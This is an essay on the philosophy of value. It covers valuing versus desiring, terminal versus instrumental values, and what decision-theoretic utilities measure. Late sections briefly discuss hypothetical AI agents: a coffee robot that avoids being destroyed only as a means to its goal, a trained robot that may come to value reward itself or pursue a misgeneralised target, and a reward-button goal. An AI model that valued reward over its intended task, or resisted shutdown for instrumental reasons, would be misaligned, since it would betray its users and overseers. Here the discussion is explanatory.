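The account doesn't imply that appetites are bad. Many people value eating partly because they get hungry, and would be sorry to live on tasteless capsules that removed hunger. The account also doesn't imply that a strict conscience always reveals a person's values. Someone brought up to think divorce is wicked may feel guilty about leaving a marriage even if she sees no justification for staying in it. Watson says that her aversion to divorce comes from her upbringing, and that having this aversion doesn't mean she values staying married.

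He also has an answer to the regress. A person can reject some of her ends and principles only on the basis of others she accepts. She can't step back from all of them at once, because she would have no point of view left to judge from. This shows that she needs some evaluative judgements, but not that each of them is hers in any deeper sense than the addict's shame was his. A judgement can come from upbringing as easily as a desire can, and she may never have had a reason to question it.

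The more common objection is that people can judge something to be good without valuing it. Zhang describes a music lover who has studied death metal, been to several concerts and come to think that it is good music, but who decides that it isn't for her and isn't worth the headaches. Zhang notes that Watson himself argued in 1987 that valuing something and judging it good are different.

We could try to fix this by requiring a desire as well as a judgement. Alfred Mele calls this combination valuing "in a thin sense". Zhang's example of Peta suggests that it is still not enough. Peta thinks ice cream sandwiches are delicious and a better source of vitamins than fruit. She is eating one now only to win a bet with her friends, and she would rarely buy one otherwise. She has both the judgement and the desire, but the two are unconnected. Peter also thinks ice cream sandwiches are good, and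 he eats one every Sunday mainly for the reasons that make him think so. He seems to value them in a way that Peta doesn't.

### Policies and plans

A person's judgements about what is good also leave many choices open. Ana may think learning the cello and learning Portuguese are equally worthwhile but have time for only one. If she takes up the cello and arranges her evenings around it, the cello becomes important in her life in a way that Portuguese does not, even though she still thinks the two are equally worthwhile.

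Cases like this partly motivate the account that the philosopher Michael Bratman has developed in papers since the 1990s. Bratman sees people as planners who settle some questions in advance so that they can coordinate what they do over months and years. Some of their plans are general policies, including policies about how to deliberate. A person might have a policy of giving weight to her friends' needs when she makes decisions, or of giving no weight to her wish for revenge. Bratman calls such policies self-governing.

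Bratman answers the regress by arguing that self-governing policies count as the agent's own view because they connect her life over time, not because of how high up they are. When Ana practises on a wet evening in March, she relies on a decision she made in January and expects to stick to it in June. A passing urge to watch television doesn't connect her past and future in this way. Bratman adds that she must be satisfied with the policy, which means roughly that it doesn't conflict with her other policies. The unwilling addict could have a policy of never treating his craving as a reason, even on days when he gives in to it.

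Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, borrows part of this idea for a theory of well-being. In his version, a person values something if she has a lasting favourable attitude towards it, such as love or esteem, and stably identifies with that attitude. To identify with the attitude is to be disposed to see it as representing who she is and who she wants to be, and to treat it as justifying what she does. This condition excludes a sudden urge to knock down icicles or a compulsion to wash one's hands. Raibley also requires her to know what the thing is really like, so someone who loved a charity that turned out to be a fraud didn't value it.

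A person can have a policy of giving weight to something without caring about it. An employee could keep a firm policy of giving weight to her company's reputation for thirty years and not mind at all when the company collapses. Conversely, a father who adores his daughter may never have adopted any policy about her. He may have policies that follow from his love, such as being home for dinner, but it would be strange to say that he values her because of them.

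### Caring and its emotions

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska begins with emotion, which the employee's policy lacks. In her account, to care about someone is to be prone to a pattern of emotions that depend on how that person is doing. The father is afraid when his daughter is in danger, relieved when she is safe, proud when she succeeds and sad when she is unhappy. These emotions stay connected over time because they are all about her. He doesn't need to have any view about them in order to care about her. Jaworska argues that caring, like Bratman's policies, helps to make someone the same person over time, and so it belongs to him in a way that a passing urge does not.

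Jeffrey Seidman built on her work in 2009 and argued that valuing something consists in caring about it. He added the condition, as Zhang explains it, that a person who sees something as important is disposed to believe that considerations about it are reasons for her to act. The father's concern makes him treat "she has a fever" as a reason to leave work early, without first consulting a theory of what is valuable.

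This account easily explains the death metal listener. She thinks the music is good, but she isn't disappointed when a concert is cancelled and doesn't treat a new album as a reason to do anything. The account has more difficulty with people who wish they didn't care. Suppose a woman's former partner treated her badly, but she still worries about him and is glad when things go well for him. On reflection, she believes he doesn't deserve her concern. If caring is valuing, she values him, although she would reject her concern much as the unwilling addict rejects his craving. Seidman can reply that she may no longer believe his troubles give her reasons. But if her emotions keep making it seem as though they do, it is hard to say whether she has stopped valuing him or is still trying to stop.

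Philosophers who think caring is central disagree about what it is. *Five Theses About Caring* proposes that caring is a distinct kind of psychological state that can't be reduced to belief, desire or emotion. On that view, the father's fear and pride are effects or signs of his caring, and a calm parent might care just as much.

### Belief, emotion and reasons together

Each of these accounts captures something that the others leave out, and Samuel Scheffler's response is to combine several conditions. Scheffler, in *Equality and Tradition*, opens with an essay that separates valuing something from wanting it and from wanting to want it. On his view, someone who values a thing for itself has the following attitudes:

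- She believes that it is good or worthy.
- She is vulnerable to a range of emotions about it, depending on what happens to it.
- She tends to experience these emotions as appropriate.
- She tends to treat considerations about it as reasons for action when they are relevant to what she is deciding.

The death metal listener has the belief without the emotions, and the woman who worries about her former partner has the emotions but thinks they are inappropriate. Neither meets all the conditions. The requirement that the emotions seem appropriate also connects the belief to the feelings, which makes the account more than a list of attitudes that happen to occur together. (Elizabeth Anderson similarly ties valuing to emotions, but stresses that love, respect and admiration are different ways of doing it.)

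Peta is still a problem for accounts that combine conditions. Zhang argues that the parts of valuing must depend on one another, and that in the fullest kind of valuing they also help make someone who she is. Zhang's third customer, Petra, is a connoisseur who is interested in the art and culture of dessert and would feel a great loss if she could never taste ice cream again. Her interest in ice cream sandwiches is part of who she is, while Peter just likes them. This distinction is useful, but it would be too strict as a definition, because Peter would be upset to give up his Sunday ice cream and most people would say that he values it.

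Another objection to Scheffler is that someone can value a thing without believing it has any worth. Zhang cites the philosopher Robbie Kubala for the view that valuing doesn't require a judgement of value. A man may treasure a chipped mug from his student days and admit that there is nothing good about it. Scheffler could reply that the man believes the mug is valuable as a reminder of his youth, and this is often true. But if the man denies even that, and still searches the house when the mug goes missing, it is more natural to doubt that valuing requires such a belief than to tell him he doesn't value his mug.

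### Addicts, children, dogs and admirers

The table below shows whether each of four subjects values the thing in their column heading, according to each account. The admirer is like Zhang's listener, who thinks a kind of music is good but doesn't care about it.

| Account | Unwilling addict: the drug | Young child: a parent | Dog: its owner | Admirer: the music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desiring to desire | No | Only if the child has desires about desires | No | Only if she wishes she wanted it |
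| Evaluative judgement | No | Only once the child can judge what is worthwhile | No | Yes, if the judgement ever moves her |
| Self-governing policies | No | Only once the child can adopt policies | No | No |
| Caring | No, if he only craves it | Yes for Jaworska; Seidman also requires a sense of reasons | Yes, if dogs can care | No |
| Scheffler's combination | No | Only once the child has beliefs about worth | No | No |

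These accounts give the same answer about the addict because of how Frankfurt described him. But an addict who was delighted with his addiction, and would do anything to restore his craving if it faded, might value the drug according to all of them.

For the child and the dog, the answer depends on whether valuing requires reflection. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt counts both as wantons because he thinks that neither children nor non-human animals have second-order volitions. His use of "person" seems a bit stipulative, according to the notes, since we would normally call a human adult a person even if he had no such volitions. Watson similarly says that we normally think of animals as having no evaluational system, only appetites and perhaps passions. A dog may be torn between wanting the meat on the table and fearing a scolding, but it never thinks that one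 of these motives is unworthy of it. On this view, a dog can't act against its values because it has none.

Even if only reflective agents have values, a dog that always picks chicken over biscuits has a preference on most of the accounts in the earlier sections. But we would then need another word for what distinguishes the dog's attachment to its owner from its interest in dinner. The dog loses interest in dinner once it has eaten, but its attachment lasts. It is distressed when its owner leaves, excited when she comes back and perhaps uneasy when she cries. Accounts based on caring treat this difference as one between wanting and valuing. *Five Theses About Caring*, for example, claims that some animals can care and that to care is to value.

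Jaworska has another reason not to make valuing require too much reflection. In earlier work, she argued that people with Alzheimer's disease who can no longer plan their lives may still be able to value things. A woman who can't remember her weekly routine, let alone keep to a policy, may still care very much about being useful to others. If valuing required Bratman's policies, her family would have to regard her wish to help as a mere want and have less reason to respect it when making decisions for her.

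A hiring committee is almost the reverse of the dog. It can adopt a policy of giving weight to good teaching, write down its principles and vote to revise them, but it doesn't feel disappointed when a good teacher turns down the job. The committee could therefore have values of its own under an account based on policies, but not under one that requires emotion, even if its individual members care about teaching.

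### Whether valuing has to show in choice

If someone claims to value honesty but lies whenever it is convenient, we have reason to doubt the claim. Watson agrees that values must be connected to action, but he requires only an inclination to act. If a supposed evaluation never inclined a person to act, even in appropriate circumstances, that would count against its being her evaluation at all. An unwilling addict can value sobriety even if he takes the drug every day of his life, as long as he is sometimes moved to try to stay sober.

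Michael Smith defends a similar connection in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), the symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston where Lewis's paper first appeared. When people deliberate, they judge how desirable their options are in order to choose one. If someone could judge an option desirable and still sensibly ask, "So what?", she would seem to need a further desire to do what is desirable. But if she had to reach that desire by deliberating, she would need another judgement, and the same question would arise about why that judgement moves her. Smith concludes that judging something desirable must normally be enough to produce some desire for it.

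The word "normally" allows for exceptions. Smith cites the philosopher Michael Stocker's observation that tired, ill or despairing people may see all the good they could do and feel no desire to do it. Smith responds that a person who judges something desirable is either motivated to pursue it or irrational. A depressed musician can therefore still judge that playing is worthwhile during months when she never plays. It is harder to say whether she still values it, because on Scheffler's account her feelings matter too, and depression may have dulled them. We might say that she values music because the attitudes would return if she recovered, or that she used to value it and hopes to do so again.

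Lewis's definition connects valuing to choice less directly. Someone who wants to want a sober life may not want one, so we should expect him to try to change his desires if he gets the chance, but not necessarily to choose sobriety. If offered a pill that would remove the craving, the unwilling addict would have a reason to take it that the wanton lacks. A revealed preference theorist could count this hypothetical choice among those that make up the addict's preferences. But the choice wouldn't establish what he values, because the wanton might take the same pill to save money or to please his doctor.

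People can value something even when they have almost no choices to make about it. A widower may value his late wife as much as he ever did, although he can no longer do anything for her. He might show this by keeping her letters, unless he has lost them. On the accounts that include emotion, his grief can be evidence of what he values even when no decision depends on it. A theorist who looks only at choices could ask what he would do if he could have one more day with her. His answer would be some evidence of what he values, but he grieves because he will never have that choice.

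## Terminal and instrumental values

A terminal value is something an agent values for its own sake. The widower values his wife this way, not for anything she could still do for him. An instrumental value is something an agent values because it expects that thing to lead to something else it values. Much of what people want is instrumental. Ana, for example, wants her keys only to get into her flat, and wouldn't need them if the door were always open. Philosophers also call terminal values ends and instrumental values means. The distinction applies whether valuing is a pattern in choice, a mental state or a kind of caring, because it concerns how an agent's values depend on each other and on its beliefs.

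### Outcomes and acts

Everyday language blurs the distinction. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) notes that we use the word "want" both for saving a sister's life and for giving her penicillin. He first defines instrumental values as desirable only for their expected consequences and terminal values as desirable whatever follows, but this definition doesn't quite work. He wouldn't save his sister if doing so would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, yet her life still isn't just a means of avoiding black holes.

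So he describes a simple decision-maker with four parts:

- a list of possible outcomes (the sister lives, the sister dies)
- a list of possible actions (give penicillin, don't give it)
- a utility function over the outcomes (1 if she lives, 0 if she dies)
- a probability function, which says how likely each outcome is after each action (she lives with probability 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without).

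Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3, so the decision-maker gives it. An outcome here is everything that happens as a result of an action. This resolves the puzzle about the black hole, because the sister recovering and a black hole then swallowing the Earth count as a single outcome with a very low utility.

Terminal values correspond to the utilities of outcomes. Acts have only expected utilities, which the decision-maker calculates from those utilities and its beliefs. Yudkowsky compares confusing utilities with expected utilities to a type error in programming, where a program treats one kind of data as another. Both can be written as numbers, but they are different kinds of quantity, like wind speed and temperature.

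He uses this to answer a philosopher who claims that everyone is selfish, and that a mother helps her son only because believing he is well makes her happy. But she might die pushing him out of the path of a truck, which wouldn't make her happy. The philosopher replies that she must still have valued that choice above the others. In the model, this is true of every choice, because the decision-maker always picks the act with the highest expected utility, so it doesn't show which outcomes she cared about. She has to imagine her son alive in order to act, but she is trying to bring about his survival, not her own thought of it.

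Yudkowsky also tells a story about someone who puts his car keys in his pocket to drive to a supermarket for chocolate. He then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, so he takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza. The story has no numbers, but we can add some. Suppose that having chocolate is worth 10 to him, driving costs 1, and he thinks the shop has chocolate with probability 0.9. A successful trip is then worth 9, a wasted one −1, and staying at home without chocolate 0. The expected utility of driving is

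0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8.

After the news, the probability of finding chocolate is 0, so driving is worth −1. If the pizza is certain to arrive, satisfies him as well as chocolate would and costs 3, ordering it is worth 7 both before and after the news.

| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Having chocolate | 10 | 10 |
| Driving to the shop | 8 | −1 |
| Ordering the pizza | 7 | 7 |
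| Staying at home without chocolate | 0 | 0 |

The news changes his belief about where to find chocolate, and so changes his best plan, but he values chocolate as much as before. Someone who saw him put the keys back might wrongly conclude that he had lost interest in it.

### When the causal link breaks

Yudkowsky notes that the simple model has no real place for instrumental values, such as having the keys or being at the shop, because it contains no steps between an act and its outcome. Instrumental values appear once we represent how events lead to other events. If being at the shop usually leads to chocolate, however one gets there, a planner can treat being at the shop as a goal and work out how to reach it. Yudkowsky considers instrumental value to be just this kind of shortcut, which saves the planner from calculating every possible sequence of actions from the beginning.

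A shortcut can achieve an immediate goal but defeat its purpose. A person who needs to get into her car would not tear off the door with a steam shovel, even though that would get her in. She wants to get in so she can drive, and she has to check that her way of getting in won't prevent that.

Instrumental values also should not be added to the value of what they lead to. If the man has no other way to get chocolate, the keys are worth 8 to him, because they let him make a trip worth 8 instead of staying at home. Adding this 8 to the 10 for the chocolate would count the chocolate twice. An instrumental value depends on the alternatives as well as on the end. If he can order the pizza, the keys are worth only 1, the difference between the trip and the next best plan.

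This lets us test whether an agent values something purely as a means. If it does, it will stop valuing the thing when it no longer believes the thing leads to anything else it values. The test depends on what the agent believes, even if the belief is false. The trip was worth 8 to the man until he turned on the radio, although the chocolate was already gone. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the same reasoning to a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to avoid being hit by a truck, because it couldn't then deliver the coffee. It doesn't need to fear death to have this reason, and it would destroy itself if that were the best way to get the coffee delivered.

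The test also helps sort disagreements. Two people may argue about banning guns because one thinks a ban would reduce crime and the other thinks it would increase crime. Evidence about crime could lead them to agree if reducing crime is all either wants from the law. If one of them also values the freedom to own a gun for its own sake, they could agree about every effect of the ban and still disagree about whether to have it.

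The test doesn't always give a clear result for real people. Ana might pick up her office keys out of habit on a public holiday, even though she knows the office is closed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* limits its claim to a "well-functioning mind", in which instrumental goals last only as long as they are useful. The test also concerns what an agent would value if its beliefs changed. Whether choices alone can reveal this is a separate problem.

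### Where a thing's value comes from

Many writers use "intrinsic value" as another name for terminal value. The wiki page *Terminal Value* (JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, last updated in 2014) does this and also calls instrumental values "extrinsic". The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1983) argued in *Two distinctions in goodness* that this usage treats two different contrasts as one. The contrast between ends and means is about how we value things, while the one between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness is about whether a thing has its value in itself or gets it from something else.

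On her view, people can value a thing as an end even if it is good because they take an interest in it. If we ignore this, we may conclude that anything that must be pleasant to be good is merely a means to pleasure. Ana's coffee might be worth nothing to her if she didn't enjoy it, but that doesn't mean she drinks it to produce a separate feeling and would be just as happy to get that feeling from a pill.

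In *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, Langton (2007) accepts that there are two contrasts but thinks Korsgaard's version leaves something out. She imagines a man, Rudolph, who values his wedding ring because of his marriage. He values it for the sake of something else, but not as a means, because he doesn't treasure it for its effects. Langton therefore reserves "instrumental" for valuing a thing for its effects, and treats this as only one way of valuing it for the sake of something else. She adds that things can have instrumental value even when nobody values them, as penicillin did for thousands of years before anyone discovered what it could do.

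Once we separate the value a thing has from the way someone values it, the two can come apart in many ways. Most of these cases are Langton's:

| Thing | Value it has | How someone values it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | As a means | A miser values it for its own sake |
| A person | In herself | A schemer values her only as a means |
| A painting by Picasso | From being Picasso's work | A philistine values it for impressing his friends |
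| A tattered teddy bear | None | A child values it for its own sake |

Only the last column is about terminal and instrumental values in the sense used here. The child can value the teddy bear terminally even if it is worthless, and saying so doesn't commit us to any view about what is really good.

In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) distinguish two meanings of the claim that a thing's value has a source. The source could be the features that make the thing good, or whatever makes those features count. They compare this to chess, where the positions of the pieces make a move legal, but only because people have agreed on the rules. Similarly, even if coffee has value because Ana likes it, she may like it entirely for its taste. So the fact that value depends on our interests doesn't show that we value things for their relations to something else.

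Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think a dress that belonged to Princess Diana is a better example. Its admirers value it because of who owned it, which is a fact about its history rather than its fabric or cut. The two philosophers grant that a wish to feel connected to Diana may help to explain this attitude, but they don't think people who idolise her value the dress only as a means to that connection.

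These cases show that when the test finds that a change of belief makes someone stop valuing a thing, we still need to ask whether the belief was about the thing's effects. If Rudolph learned that a jeweller had swapped his ring for an identical copy, he would probably stop treasuring it, but the belief he lost would be about where the ring came from, not about what it could do for him.

### Mixed values and parts of an end

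People often value the same thing both ways. Suppose the taste of a cup of coffee is worth 3 to Ana and being alert at work is worth 4. She thinks coffee raises her chance of being alert from 20% to 70%. If these values simply add up, the cup is worth

3 + (0.7 − 0.2) × 4 = 5.

If she learns that the coffee is decaffeinated but tastes the same, its value falls to 3. The test removes the instrumental part and leaves the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives similar examples. Someone can admire a finely balanced tool that he also uses, or like a stylish suit that may also impress an employer.

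A part of an end is different from a cause of it. Suppose Ana wants to spend an evening having dinner and talking with a friend. Buying the food helps bring the evening about, while the conversation is part of it. She would lose nothing she wanted if the food turned up by itself, but without the conversation she would not have the evening she wanted. Philosophers sometimes call a part of an end a constitutive means. In Yudkowsky's model, buying the food affects the probability of the good outcome, while the conversation is included in the outcome and affects its utility.

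The American philosopher John Dewey drew this contrast when he wrote about schools. In *Educational Values*, he described studies as ingredients of a larger whole rather than means to it. He thought pupils should at some point enjoy arithmetic for itself, just as they might enjoy poetry. If they never do, he argued, they will get less out of it when they use it for something else.

The parts of a valuable whole may be worth nothing on their own. A joke's set-up and punchline, for example, may be worth 10 together but nothing separately. Neither is merely a means to the other, and there is no obvious way to divide the 10 between them. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) similarly separates whether we value something non-instrumentally from whether it is of ultimate concern or only contributes value to something larger. A list of terminal values with a number next to each would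 therefore miss some of what people care about, because the numbers may belong only to certain combinations.

### Means that become ends

Most people want money for what they can buy with it. If the government announced that all banknotes would be worthless tomorrow, they would spend what they could today and throw away the rest. A miser who values money for itself would keep his. Before the announcement, he might have lived just like a cautious saver who was worried about losing her job, but her reason for keeping money would disappear once it could no longer buy anything.

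In Yudkowsky's model, a means can't become an end while the utility function stays the same. This leaves two explanations for someone who hoards worthless banknotes. His utility function may have changed, so that he now values having them. Or he may still be relying on the old shortcut that money is worth having, without noticing that it no longer works. If he stops as soon as someone reminds him that the notes are worthless, the second explanation is more likely. If he knows they are worthless and would still be heartbroken to lose them, we have good reason to say that money has become an end for him.

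Dewey's account of habit suggests how an instrumental value could become a terminal one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a society may go on avoiding a food long after everyone has forgotten the original reason, and people become emotionally attached to their habits. A miser may have begun by saving for his old age and come to love saving for its own sake. His attachment would at first have been a side effect of a useful habit, but it could survive after the habit stopped being useful.

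*Terminal Value*, by JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, says that a similar change happened in humans in general. Friendship, curiosity and joy helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and what was instrumental to reproduction has become terminal for us. The miser's case is different because the miser once wanted money for what it could buy. Natural selection explains why people value friendship, but our ancestors never made friends in order to pass on their genes.

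### Dewey on revising ends

So far, we have assumed that an agent already has its ends and only needs to find the means. In "Theory of Valuation" (1939), Dewey argued that this gets deliberation wrong, because people find out what an end is worth by working out what it would take to reach it. He thought any end could be revised in this way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Dewey's view with a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She finds a log long enough to reach across, but it is narrow, her balance is poor and a fall could injure her badly. She also notices a hungry-looking bear on the other side. The lake now seems much less attractive, and she decides not to go. Dewey thought it would have been irrational for her to treat reaching the lake as a fixed end before she knew what getting there would involve and what would happen when she arrived. McDonald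 points out in *Dewey's Theory of Values* that Dewey also thought the care people take over the means is better evidence of how much they value an end than what they say about it.

The standard objection is that all this judging of means must depend on some end that we don't judge in the same way. Suppose Ana values friendship only because it makes her happy, and happiness only because it makes her a better friend. Let f be the value of a unit of friendship and h the value of a unit of happiness, and suppose each unit of one produces half a unit of the other. Then

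f = 0.5h and h = 0.5f.

It follows that f = 0.25f, so both values must be 0. If happiness is also worth 3 in itself, then h = 3 + 0.5f, which gives h = 4 and f = 2. When each link passes on only part of the value, something must have value of its own for anything else to be worth getting. McDonald notes that many things can be intrinsically valuable without any of them being the highest good.

Dewey agrees that deliberation must stop at what he calls "the brute act of holding something dear". The woman would not have turned back if she hadn't cared about being injured. But he adds that people can later question whatever they took for granted, perhaps because of what happened when they acted on it.

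A defender of fixed ends can give a stronger reply, which is that the woman's ends never changed. Suppose that reaching the lake is worth 10 to her, a bad injury is worth −60, and she thinks she has a 20% chance of falling. If we leave out the bear, crossing the log is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−60) = −4,

so she stays where she is. If someone built a bridge, she would cross at once, because reaching the lake safely is still worth 10. The ditch taught her what the trip would cost, just as the radio taught the man with the car keys that his trip would be wasted. What she revised was a plan, and she revised it by appealing to ends she already had.

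This reply works for the ditch, but Dewey has another example that is harder to explain this way. A man who usually cares more about cheapness and durability than about style needs a suit for job interviews. He doesn't yet know how much style should count, and he has to decide by looking at the suits and thinking about how he will use them. He may never have compared these combinations of price, style and occasion before, in which case his deliberation filled a gap in his preferences, and he didn't already have a utility for every combination. He may also come to like stylish clothes more, which would change his values and not just his beliefs.

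It is less clear how deliberation changes what people like. Eames (1961), in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*, complains that Dewey never properly explains how immediate enjoyment turns into considered judgement. Dewey sometimes writes as though enjoyment passes smoothly into judgement, and elsewhere says that something must first go wrong. He later said that the difference between the two was one of emphasis and admitted that he had separated them too sharply. Eames thinks this leaves new problems, since Dewey must still avoid reducing all valuing to either immediate feeling or thought.

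Dewey is right that people often discover what they want while working out how to get it, and that their ends can change. But a terminal value doesn't have to be permanent; it only has to be something an agent values for its own sake at a given time. When the woman turns back, the log loses its value because she no longer wants to cross, but the lake would keep its value if someone took away the log. As long as one value depends on another in this way and not the reverse, we can distinguish ends from means, even if the ends later change.

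### Whether people can list their terminal values

If someone asks Ana why she wants to be alert at work, she may say she wants to do her job well. If they then ask why she wants that, she may mention her salary, her colleagues or her pride. Eventually she will probably say she just wants it. This could mean that she has reached a terminal value, or only that she hasn't thought any further.

Yudkowsky doubts that people can give a complete account of their values and how each derives from the others. Moral beliefs about means and about ends feel much the same, and people probably don't remember everything that led them to each belief. Someone who wants to ban guns in order to reduce crime may need a moment to realise that she wants less crime for the sake of people's lives and happiness. We can try to trace these connections by asking what she would want in imaginary situations, such as one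 where guns had no effect on crime, but a badly chosen situation can mislead us.

In *Terminal Value*, JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek suggest survival, health, friendship, status, love and several other candidates for terminal values. But they say that people's terminal values are often inconsistent and changeable, and that it isn't known whether people have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones. Ana may want to be a good friend partly because it makes her happy and partly for her friends' sake, and she may have no settled view about what she would do if the two conflicted. In that case, introspection might not tell her whether being a good friend is a terminal value for her, because there might be no fact about it.

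This doubt is more serious for the idea of a complete list than for the distinction between terminal and instrumental values. Ana can be certain that she wants her keys only as a means, even if she can't say where the chain of reasons ends. She can also know that she doesn't love her friends merely for the favours they do her. It is harder to sort all her values at once, because many of them support each other and some belong only to combinations, as with the joke.

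### Rewards used in training

An artificial agent's terminal values might seem easier to list, since its designers can write down a reward function. This function assigns numbers to states or steps, and theorists model an agent as maximising the sum of these numbers over time. *Terminal Value* says that if an artificial general intelligence has a utility or reward function, its terminal value is to maximise that function.

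This is roughly right for a machine that contains the function and uses it to compare plans. Even then, saying that the machine values maximising the function can be misleading. If the function assigns 1 to outcomes in which someone's sister lives and 0 to the others, the machine picks plans it expects will save her. It doesn't have to care about the number, any more than the mother has to care about her thought of her son.

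In reinforcement learning, a training program usually calculates a reward after the agent acts, then adjusts the agent's internal settings to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. The reward helps shape the agent, but the trained agent need not represent the reward internally.

Suppose engineers train a robot to bring Ana coffee, giving it a reward of 1 whenever it puts a cup on her desk. Her desk is next to the window throughout the training. The robot goes there half the time at first and 99% of the time by the end. It might now be aiming for Ana's desk, the window or wherever it expects to be rewarded. All three aims would have earned the same rewards, so we can't tell from the rewards alone which one the robot has. If Ana moves her desk to the opposite wall, a robot that aims for the window will go to the wrong place, even though it was rewarded only for putting cups on her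 desk.

Similarly, natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors reproduce, but the people it produced want food, company and sex, and many of them use contraception. Knowing what shaped an agent can suggest what it might value, but we have to study the agent to find out whether it does.

An agent could still come to value reward itself. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes keeping a reward button pressed in a list of imaginary goals, along with calculating digits of pi and filling the universe with diamond. A robot that valued reward would bring Ana her coffee only as a means to get it. If the engineers turned off the rewards after training and the robot knew this, it would have no reason to keep bringing the coffee. A robot that valued Ana's having coffee still would.

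## How utility relates to judging something good

Engineers choose the numbers in a reward function, so they know what they meant by them. The utilities of decision theory come from an agent's own preferences, and it is harder to say what they measure. Ana's utility for tea is 0.7, on a scale where hot water is 0 and coffee is 1. This could be a summary of her preferences, meaning only that she chooses among gambles as if tea were worth 0.7. It could be the strength of a desire, meaning that she wants tea instead of water seven tenths as much as she wants coffee instead of water. Or it could be an amount of good, meaning that swapping water for tea does her seven tenths as much good as swapping it for coffee.

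These readings give different results for the unwilling addict. He chooses the drug over almost anything else and craves it intensely, so the drug gets a high number on the first two readings. It gets a very low number on the third, and he would readily agree with that number.

The economist and philosopher John Broome blames some of the confusion on the word "utility" itself. In his essay *Utility*, he points out that economists came to use the word for a person's own good, and that this meaning persists alongside the modern one. In *Lessons from economics*, he asks philosophers to stop using "utility" for a person's good, since English already has "good" and "wellbeing".

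### Wanting money less or disliking risk

An agent's utilities come from what she would risk to get one thing instead of another, so they may reflect her attitude to gambling as well as how strongly she wants each thing. She can turn down a gamble because she doesn't want the prize very much or because she doesn't like gambling.

Suppose Beth and Carl are choosing between sums of money. Beth maximises expected utility, and her utility for x pounds is √x, so each extra pound matters less to her than the one before. Every pound matters equally to Carl, but he is cautious, so he values a gamble by taking the worst amount it could give him and adding the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory of this kind, which separates how much an agent wants each outcome from how she feels about risk.

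If we offer Beth and Carl each a ticket that pays x pounds with probability p and otherwise nothing, both will value it at p²x pounds, whatever the prize and odds. Beth's expected utility from the ticket is p√x, which is also her utility for p²x pounds in cash. Carl starts from 0 and adds p² × x. Each would pay up to 25 pounds for an even chance of 100, and up to 1 pound for a 10% chance of it. Their choices about such tickets therefore can't show us that Beth cares less about each extra pound as she gets more, while Carl is wary of risk.

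They disagree when both prizes are worth having. For an even chance of 100 or 36 pounds, we get

For an even chance of 100 or 36 pounds, Beth's expected utility is 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √36 = 8, which is her utility for 64 pounds. Carl values the same gamble at 36 + 0.5² × (100 − 36) = 52 pounds.

Carl's way of choosing violates the Independence axiom, although this can't be seen from the simple tickets. Beth and Carl are both indifferent between 25 pounds in cash and an even chance of 100. Suppose we toss a coin first, and give them 36 pounds on heads and one of those two options on tails. Independence requires them to be indifferent about which option they get on tails. Beth is indifferent, because she values the whole package at 30.25 pounds either way, but Carl prefers the cash, because he values the package at 27.75 pounds with the cash and 24.25 pounds with the gamble.

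Even if someone passes every such test, as Beth does, her utilities may not measure how much she wants the money. Suppose Dana makes exactly the same choices as Beth, but wants each pound as much as the last and dislikes risk in a way that happens to fit the axioms. She maximises the average of the square root of how much she wants each outcome. Her utility for 100 pounds is therefore only twice her utility for 25, although she wants it four times as much.

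The economist Kenneth Arrow made this point in 1951, in a passage that Broome quotes. He wrote that we could replace a person's utilities with their squares and describe her as maximising the expected square root of the new numbers. Ana's number for tea would then be 0.49 instead of 0.7, and the description would be clumsier but fit her choices just as well. Cubing her utilities caused trouble earlier only because we kept taking plain averages instead of changing the rule along with the numbers.

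Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, acknowledge in a footnote that all standard decision theories build attitudes to risk into their measure of desirability. These theories construct the scale by assuming that the agent is neutral about risks to desirability itself. This convention is harmless if utility only summarises preferences, but it gives the wrong answer if we want to know how strongly Dana desires something. For that, we would have to look at something besides her gambles, such as how disappointed she is when she loses a second hundred pounds after losing a first. A revealed preference theorist could reply that Beth and Dana have the same preferences and that there is nothing else to get wrong, though a mentalist would be reluctant to accept that.

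### Whether the numbers measure good

The same problem affects the third reading. Broome calls the assumption that risk to a person's good is neutral "Bernoulli's Hypothesis", after Daniel Bernoulli, who seems to have made it in 1738. Suppose the goodness of someone's day depends only on how many hours she spends thinking about philosophy. According to the hypothesis, an hour for certain is as good for her as an even chance of two hours or none. Broome finds this implausible, since the safe option may well be better. Bernoulli saw that a gamble can be worse than its average payout in money, and Broome thinks he could easily have said the same about its average payout in good.

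John Harsanyi, an economist who used expected utility theory to defend utilitarianism, argued in 1975 that utilities belong in ethics. He thought their main use was to measure the "subjective importance" a person gives to her various goals, not her attitude to risk. Broome thinks the word "utility" misled Harsanyi. The theory defines utilities by their role in choices under risk, so any importance they measure is importance for making those choices.

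The dispute matters because of a theorem Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that "better for" each person and "better overall" both satisfy the expected utility axioms. Suppose too that if a prospect is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, it is better overall. Then we can choose a utility function for each person so that the overall value of any prospect is the sum of everyone's expected utilities. Harsanyi took this to prove utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit him with the first compelling arguments for summing well-being, which earlier utilitarians had taken for granted.

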